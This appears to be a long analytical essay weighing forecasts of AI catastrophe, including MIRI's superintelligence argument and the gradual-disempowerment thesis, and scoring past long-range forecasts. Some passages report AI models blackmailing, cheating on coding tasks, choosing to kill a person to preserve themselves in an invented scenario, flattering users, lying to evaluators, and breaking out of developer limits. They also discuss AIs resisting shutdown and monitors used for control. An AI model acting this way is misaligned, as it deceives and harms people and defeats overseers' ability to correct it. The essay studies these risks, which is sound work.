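The second step relies partly on a comparison with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left us craving ice cream. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares want that response to be an international treaty.

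We can predict that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose because we can count the possible tickets. If players choose six numbers out of 49, about 14 million tickets are possible and one wins the jackpot. Physicists can make a similar calculation to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, since vastly more arrangements of the molecules correspond to lukewarm water than to ice in hot water. Yudkowsky and Soares think only a tiny share of an AI's possible goals would leave room for people, but nobody has a list of those goals to count. Even if the share is tiny, developers don't choose goals at random, so the chance of a good outcome also depends on how well training works.

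Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found a dozen examples. Some have come true, such as the prediction that chess programs would stop throwing away their queens. At least one failed, because the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived when her airliner broke up in mid-air in 1972, though anyone would have expected her to die. The book mentions her as a reason for hope. The predictions about superintelligence are all untested. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would choose to.

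### Losing to a stronger chess player

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, uses chess to explain how someone can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the path. You would have to play as well as the chess program Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you.

Chess ratings turn this into numbers. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

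1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, the weaker chess player's expected score is about 9% when the rating gap is 400 points, 1% when it is 800 and 0.1% when it is 1,200. The formula uses only the two ratings, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the players' openings or tactics can still be nearly certain who will win when the gap is large.

This kind of forecast requires knowing the stronger player's goal. Programmers built Stockfish to win, and as MIRI notes, nothing its opponent does will make it try less hard to win. Nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. MIRI thinks this hardly matters, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. Even an AI whose only goal was to move a ball up a hill would have a reason to stop people from getting in its way, changing its goal or switching it off.

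So the argument replaces a known goal with a claim about nearly all goals. The claim is plausible for an AI that pursues one goal without limit, but less convincing for an AI that would stop once it had done a task well enough, or whose goals included respecting limits people set. Also, one chess player can win only if the other loses, whereas an AI and humanity might both get much of what they want.

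The forecaster also has to know how much stronger the stronger player is. Chess ratings come from many past games in which both sides started with the same pieces. There is no such record for people against a superintelligence, and the two sides would not start with equal resources. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess programs to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. A grandmaster with plenty of time to think would probably beat even the best program if the program started without its queen. People would enter a conflict with control of armies, power stations and the computers that the AI runs on.

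Kraus thinks people could add to this advantage by using cheaper AIs to monitor the strongest ones and by improving security at AI companies and biology laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody had anticipated. They also expect the other AIs to side with it, because people would not know how to control them either. People's advantage would shrink anyway if they put AI in charge of more of their equipment.

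MIRI expects AI to pass quickly through the human level, as it did in the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against a professional to never losing one. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, started with no knowledge of strategy and surpassed every human player after three days of practice. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately. Nobody can run millions of trial wars or economies, so AI could improve much more slowly at steering real-world events.

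### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. They say this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work and thinking, so they tend to fail if they neglect people too badly. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. Their argument doesn't assume an AI that wants power.

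In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People earn money by working, and their spending gives companies a reason to provide what they want. But companies have strong reasons to replace workers with AI, which is cheap to copy, never needs to rest, and doesn't have to be paid a minimum wage. When people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes AI even harder to do without.

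The effect on people can be hard to see at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If AI quadruples output and workers' share falls to 20%, they receive 80. They are a third richer, but companies now earn most of their money from other buyers and have less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

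Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their people.

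The comparison is useful, but it also shows that dependence is not the only factor. Norway grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries compete for their votes. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners benefit from institutions that still depend on everyone else.

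Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI can now write, select and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of instructions can now get Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, to behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how an idea could spread because AI reproduces it easily.

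Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which helps it automate more. Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on a government that no longer needs them. Competition puts any company or country that opts out at a disadvantage, and there may never be a single moment when people clearly have to resist.

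Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still prevent this loss of influence, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so. The first part of their argument is strong, since institutions that replace people with AI will need people less. It is much less certain that people would then lose their influence for good, because that depends on whether laws, elections and property rights hold up once governments and companies no longer need people's work.

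### Many routes or many steps?

Forecasters who agree about all of these mechanisms can still reach very different probabilities if they combine them differently. Suppose there are ten independent routes to an outcome, each with a 20% chance, and one is enough. The chance of reaching the outcome is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Now suppose the outcome instead requires five independent steps, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%, even though each step is four times as likely as each route.

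Quirk sees the book's chapter on how a superintelligence would win as arguing that many routes lead to the same outcome, so finding one story implausible doesn't refute the claim. Kraus's three questions are closer to a series of steps that must all go badly. He asks how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people will do before then. If each had an 80% chance of going badly, the chance that all three do would be 51%. At 50% each, it would be 12.5%.

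Both pictures can apply to the same argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, a 60% chance that it then has dangerous goals, and ten independent routes by which it could win, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one route works is 89%, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.89, or 48%. Adding more routes can't raise this above 54%, the chance that the first two steps both happen. A longer list of ways for an AI to win therefore does little to settle a disagreement about its goals.

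The calculations also assume that the routes are independent of each other and that the steps are too, which is unrealistic. For example, good monitoring could block many routes at once. Suppose society's defences are equally likely to be good or poor, and each route has a 5% chance of succeeding if they are good and a 35% chance if they are poor. Each route still has a 20% chance on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 89% to 69%.

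Steps can also depend on one another. If the first has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all of them happen rises from 33% to 65%. But if each step alarms people and makes them resist the next, the chance could be lower than 33%.

| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten routes of 20% each, one is enough | 89% | 20% | 100% |
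| Five steps of 80% each, all are needed | 33% | 0% | 80% |

The two ranges overlap from 20% to 80%, so counting routes or steps settles very little without knowing how they affect one another. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, attempts part of this. He considers harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and argues that together they could do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Disinformation, for example, could make it harder for a democracy to respond to mass unemployment. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks, which could make several of the harms less likely at once.

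The number of steps depends partly on how the argument is presented. A critic can split one 80% step into two, but each must then have a chance of about 89% to leave the total unchanged. If the critic gives both new steps 80%, the total falls without justification. A supporter can similarly inflate the total by listing three versions of one cyberattack as separate routes.

### Can anything count against the forecast?

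In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory on today's AI. They complain that friendly behaviour never counts against the theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares can always answer that developers trained the AI to seem friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

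Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence, in the form of behavior they say we would expect from AIs with alien drives. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, another Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks, and several models choosing to kill a person to save themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented. They also mention xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update, and chatbots driving people to delusion or suicide.

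Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is rare, and that it is human rather than alien. Blackmail and flattery are indeed familiar human faults, but a superintelligence that resorted to blackmail for human reasons could still be extremely dangerous.

Both sides should count evidence in the same way. If an observation would make a theory more likely, its absence must make the theory less likely. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of attempting blackmail in a test if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. Seeing blackmail would double the odds that they are right, and not seeing it would cut those odds to a third of what they were. Billions of harmless conversations should also lower the odds, but perhaps not by much, because we would expect a chatbot trained to be polite to usually be polite whether or not they are right.

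MIRI does predict that the first AIs that try to deceive their testers will be bad at it, and that this will lead some observers to dismiss the danger. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to keep instructions secret, and the model reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. This fits the prediction, but we would see the same clumsy attempts even if AI never became good at deception.

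The more important disagreement is about whether safety methods that work on weak AIs will work on strong ones. Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found problems and fixed them. They expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft, are hard to switch off but can't take over the world. Developers could keep correcting mistakes during that period. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution, because evolution could only act on genes, whereas training adjusts every part of the network that determines an AI's behaviour.

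Yudkowsky and Soares expect a point after which a mistake can't be corrected, so the method for making AI safe has to work the first time. Kraus says they don't make clear why the break would be so sharp, and he thinks earlier AIs might help make later ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. That seems too strong, since an AI could still help with parts of the problem that people can check. But even if progress is slow, some of the difficulty remains, because developers would at some point have to rely on an AI that could defeat them, after testing their methods only on AIs that couldn't.

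Mechanize's founders have a similar problem, since their forecast of full automation has no deadline. Their safety claim is easier to test because it implies that new models should keep getting easier to control. The Hugging Face break-in and the later escape by one of OpenAI's models are some evidence against it. OpenAI paused work after each, as believers in gradual correction would hope, but its first fixes were evidently incomplete.

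### What if people fight back?

An objection to the gradual argument came in August 2026 from a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers while their societies slide towards disaster. He says the feedback in their account always makes things worse, and wants forecasters to name the social mechanisms that could slow, redirect or reverse the slide:

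- People react to what they believe AI will do, as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail.
- Workers and voters can organise, and so can people whose incomes depend on AI.
- Early choices about technology and rules become hard to reverse.
- Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways.
- Some people grow attached to AI companions, while others resist anything that seems to limit their freedom.

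His term "social singularity" means an abrupt social change that people cause because they expect very advanced AI. The change may happen before that AI exists, and if it is large enough to stop the technology from arriving, the forecast will turn out wrong because people acted on it.

Jedlička is right that a single smooth path is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. Companies can use their profits to influence governments and public opinion, AI-run security forces could shut down protests, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Their forecast would still hold if people resisted and lost. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did lose, but Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023.

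Most of the mechanisms on Jedlička's list could also push in either direction. AI creates opponents, but also workers and investors who want more of it, and a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He acknowledges that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. A revolt that could come at any time and have either effect is as hard to rule out as a catastrophe with no date. He therefore gives good reasons to be less confident in the forecast but doesn't say how much less.

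### What should happen first?

Each of these views implies that certain things should happen well before the endpoint.

| View | What should come first | Seen by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence with the wrong goals | AIs pursue goals more persistently as they get better at long tasks | Yes, and MIRI had already noticed it in OpenAI's o1 |
| | AIs deceive their testers, badly at first | Yes, in experiments |
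| | AIs break out of the limits that developers set | Yes, including the Hugging Face break-in |
| | AIs try to gain lasting power over people | No clear case outside invented scenarios |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers' share of income falls because of AI | No clear sign |
| | AI produces more culture, and people form relationships with it | Yes, though the amount is hard to measure |
| | Governments come to depend on AI companies for most of their revenue | No |
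| Organised resistance | Opponents change how companies build or use AI | In places, such as Hollywood |
| Safety through gradual correction | Each new generation of AI is easier to control | Yes up to GPT-5, but less clearly in 2026 |

Most of the signs so far are weak evidence, because they would probably have appeared even if the endpoint never arrived. An AI has to be persistent to finish a long, useful task, whatever its goals are. AI-written songs and stories show that AI can produce culture cheaply, but people may still decide which ones succeed.

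The missing economic signs are also weak evidence. Slow adoption would explain why most firms report no effect on employment so far, whether or not Kulveit and colleagues are right. Wages could be misleading too. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI has taken over every task.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring human influence more directly. Researchers could track what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether elections still change what governments do. They give no starting values for most of these measures, so nobody can yet say whether influence has fallen. A better test would come from a country where workers' share of income had already dropped sharply. If its voters could still tax or restrict AI companies against the companies' wishes, people's influence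 would depend less on their work than Kulveit and colleagues think.

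## How accurate have long-range structural forecasts been?

It is too early to score most long-range forecasts about advanced AI. But people have been making similar forecasts about other technologies and about whole societies for more than a century, and many of those are old enough to score.

### What a fair score requires

To score a forecast fairly, we need a version written down beforehand in words that a stranger could check. One forecast from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. Whether the forecast was scored as right or wrong would depend mostly on how strictly the judge interpreted it.

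A forecast's score also means little without a simple baseline to compare it with, such as assuming that the trend continues. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was about 10 too high, as the actual figure was about 370. Measurements in Hawaii had risen from 316 in 1959 to about 327 in 1972, and extending that trend in a straight line would have given about 352 for 2000, which is about 18 too low. The straight line did worse because the yearly rise grew as people burned more fossil fuel.

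People remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. If 200 writers each predict a different upheaval, and each has a 5% chance of being right, about ten will be. Readers who hear only about those ten may conclude that upheavals are predictable.

Muehlhauser looked for a study that avoided these problems and covered a large, varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but did not find one. Past forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and usually nobody had planned to check their accuracy. Even precise forecasts can become impossible to check if governments stop publishing the relevant statistics or the country breaks up.

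### Technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate. The most accurate forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, while the least accurate included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

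Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of such estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks this means they expected that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He also points out that nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good score.

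About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this success to sustained trends, which falling costs kept going by letting more people experiment. However, he divided the 100 forecasts into nine fields, so 80% of an average-sized field would be only about nine forecasts.

This seems to support forecasting from cost curves, but a forecaster in the 1960s would have had to know which trends would last. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that someone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

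*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other people.

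### Right about the event, wrong about the date

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used about 300 technology forecasts to test whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method and subject, affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when they would happen.

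This fits the idea that direction is easier to forecast than dates, since an expert may know that a device is feasible without knowing when anyone will pay for it. But the experts also had an advantage unrelated to knowledge, because the measure doesn't correct for how easy the predicted events were. A forecaster who names only easy events will see most of them happen eventually.

Fye and colleagues found no general tendency for forecasts to place events too early or too late, so shifting every date in old forecasts by a few years wouldn't make them more accurate.

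Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the same research group. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents and was able to check 435 of them, all made ten or more years ahead. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

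By this standard, 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 1 |

We can't learn much from the two groups of only seven and eight forecasts. The expert forecasts in the table's bottom row all came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute. Trends appear to beat experts by three to one, but we can't tell whether asking experts is a bad method or this was just a bad report. Some of the report's wording was so vague that it seemed to predict things that already existed, such as the bazooka.

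Mullins found similar success rates for forecasts of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%). But the 30% rule allows longer forecasts a larger error. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years in either direction and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine. If every forecast had been allowed the same error, the longer ones would probably have had lower success rates.

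The studies also differ on whether long-range forecasts beat chance. Fye and colleagues found some evidence that they did worse than random guesses, whereas Mullins found that they did better. Both results depend on how a random guess is defined, and Muehlhauser doesn't find either definition convincing.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by collecting forecasts himself. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades, they gave roughly 82,000 probabilities for outcomes such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

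The answers to each question covered every possibility, so Tetlock could calculate how well random guessing would do. On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

Tetlock also divided the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most events with one big theory, while "foxes" combined many smaller ideas and were quicker to admit doubt. The hedgehogs did worse, especially on longer-range forecasts in their own field. This seems to count against forecasting from structural forces, since many people who do it explain events with one big theory, such as the power of competition.

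Part of the hedgehogs' problem was overconfidence, which can ruin a forecaster's score even when their theory is correct. In the earlier example, a drifting quantity has a 63% chance of being higher after one year. Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 63% every year will average 0.23, and someone who knows nothing and always says 50% will score 0.25. A hedgehog who knows the drift exactly but says 95% every year will average 0.34.

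But the hedgehogs were also worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so overconfidence only partly explains their poor accuracy. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed often defended them by saying that only the timing was off. For example, someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada within five years could say that it still would. That may be true, but the same defence makes an endpoint forecast with no date impossible to refute.

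Tetlock's results are less informative about forecasts over decades. Muehlhauser notes that the "long-term" forecasts in the book mostly covered three to five years, because few of the longer ones had come due. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for some of the longer forecasts, which people had made in 1988 and 1997 about changes over as many as 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, perhaps because a weapons programme takes years to build and leaves traces, but they did not beat them at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can help predict some slow changes decades ahead.

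### The Soviet collapse

In lectures in 1980, the sociologist Randall Collins forecast that the Soviet Union would decline and break up over the following decades. He relied on a general theory of how states gain and lose territory:

1. States with more people and wealth than their neighbours tend to expand.
2. States with enemies on few sides have an advantage over states with enemies all around them.
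3. A state that expands far enough acquires more borders and more enemies, and so loses this advantage.
4. Holding distant territory then costs more than the state can afford, and it may lose that territory quickly.

By 1980 the Soviet Union faced rivals in Europe, Asia and North America whose combined wealth far exceeded its own, and it was controlling a ring of unwilling countries. Collins published his argument in 1986. Eastern Europe broke away in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

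This was a real forecast with a stated mechanism, and most specialists at the time expected the Soviet Union to last. But a forecast with a window of several decades is more likely to come true by chance. If an empire has a 1% chance of breaking up each year, it has a 26% chance of doing so within 30 years. A correct forecast over that period can therefore multiply the odds in favour of the theory by about four at most.

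Others forecast the Soviet Union's collapse for different reasons. The dissident Andrei Amalrik expected it by the mid-1980s, after a war with China that never happened. In 1987 the historian Paul Kennedy used a similar idea of overstretch to warn of American decline, but within five years the United States was the only superpower. Overextension may well weaken states, but a forecaster has to judge which ones it will weaken enough to collapse.

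Critics also doubt that strain alone brought down the Soviet Union. The political scientist Archie Brown argued that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms caused the crisis more than they responded to one. A harsher leader might have held a poor and weakened Soviet Union together for much longer, as North Korea's rulers have done with their state. Collins would then have been right about the strain but could have been wrong about the break-up.

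In *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War* (1992), the historian John Lewis Gaddis reviewed the main schools of international relations theory and argued that none had foreseen how the Cold War would end, though many had aimed to forecast events. Kenneth Waltz, a well-known structural theorist, had argued in 1979 that a world with two dominant powers was especially stable. Gaddis thought such theorists had copied an old idea of physics while physicists were paying more attention to systems they couldn't predict.

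Gaddis's critics replied that one missed event is a poor test of a whole field. A theory that correctly gives a superpower a 2% chance of collapsing each year will seem to have failed when the collapse comes. The political scientists James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett also argued that Gaddis had neglected models with a record of successful forecasts about particular political decisions. Waltz's defenders add that his theory describes how states respond to the balance of power and does not cover changes inside a state. On that reading, the theory could not have predicted the Soviet collapse in 1991.

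Collins worked outside the schools that Gaddis reviewed, so Collins and Gaddis could both be right. But a government in 1980 had no obvious reason to trust Collins over Waltz. In a 1995 journal symposium, Collins argued that forecasts like his were possible, while Kuran argued that hidden preferences would keep making revolutions surprising. They disagreed less than it seems, because Collins was forecasting a state's decline over decades and Kuran was discussing when people would revolt.

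### Turchin and American instability

In February 2010, Peter Turchin, who had studied animal populations before turning to history, wrote in *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. He noted that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

Turchin's theory tracks three kinds of pressure that lead to unrest. Ordinary people's living standards stagnate, more people with degrees and money compete for a limited number of powerful positions, and the government's finances weaken. His model multiplies measures of the three together, so a 20% rise in each raises the total by 73%. The total measures how much pressure has built up but can't be used to predict what will set off the unrest.

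In 2020, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of protests and riots. Both had increased sharply over the decade in the United States and several western European countries. Millions of Americans joined protests in 2020 after a police officer killed George Floyd, and a crowd attacked the Capitol in January 2021. A forecast in 2010 that the previous decade's relative calm would continue would have been wrong.

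Turchin's forecast was public and specified the place and period, but he did not say how much unrest would count as a success. If unrest is about as likely to rise as to fall in a given decade, a correct forecast of a rise can at most double the odds that his theory is right. Three earlier peaks are too few to establish a 50-year cycle, especially since the expected peak around 1820 never came.

Critics can also point to the pandemic, which the model did not include. It left many people out of work or stuck at home just before the largest protests. Turchin would call this a trigger, and he never claimed to predict triggers. But protests also grew in many other parts of the world during the 2010s, so a more widespread cause, such as social media, may have contributed. Political violence has also continued since 2020, so that year may not have been the peak. A gunman tried to kill Donald Trump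 in 2024, and another killed the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025.

### AI forecasts that can now be scored

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with enough dates and numbers for its authors to grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | What happened |
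|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first, because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted.

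Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so comparing this estimate with the earlier one doesn't show that AI progress had sped up relative to the scenario.

The scenario did worst on politics and public opinion. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national effort by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, although they think the survey they chose may be a poor measure of it. By contrast, they consider the section on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. Wise found a similar pattern in forecasts from before 1940, which were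 more accurate about technology than about its effects.

The authors deserve credit for publishing their misses, but they chose the measures and judged the vaguer predictions themselves. In August they said their forecasts now assume that AI developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation or a voluntary pause would not count against them. That assumption is reasonable for studying the technology, but people who want to know when something will happen also need a forecast of the delays.

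Over 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters came to expect slower AI progress. However, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Larger groups have made the opposite mistake on some tests, underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) underestimated progress on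 three earlier tests.

Another group of forecasters did better, perhaps partly because they were looking only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 88% and the result was 81%. Lifland (2026), in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, adds that they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

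Forecasts of AGI have moved much further. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the expected wait for the first general AI system fell from about 50 years in 2020 to about six at the start of 2025. In July 2026 the site's median date was October 2032, still about six years away. If forecasters use their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. A drop this large suggests that the early forecasts were badly wrong, but it doesn't show that the new date is right.

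The Metaculus question has an unusually demanding test that includes a robot assembling a complicated model car, so an AI could transform office work years before the forecast counted as correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead defined AGI as AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute also asked about near-term progress on METR's time horizon. Those forecasts should be possible to score much sooner if METR can find enough long tasks to measure that progress.
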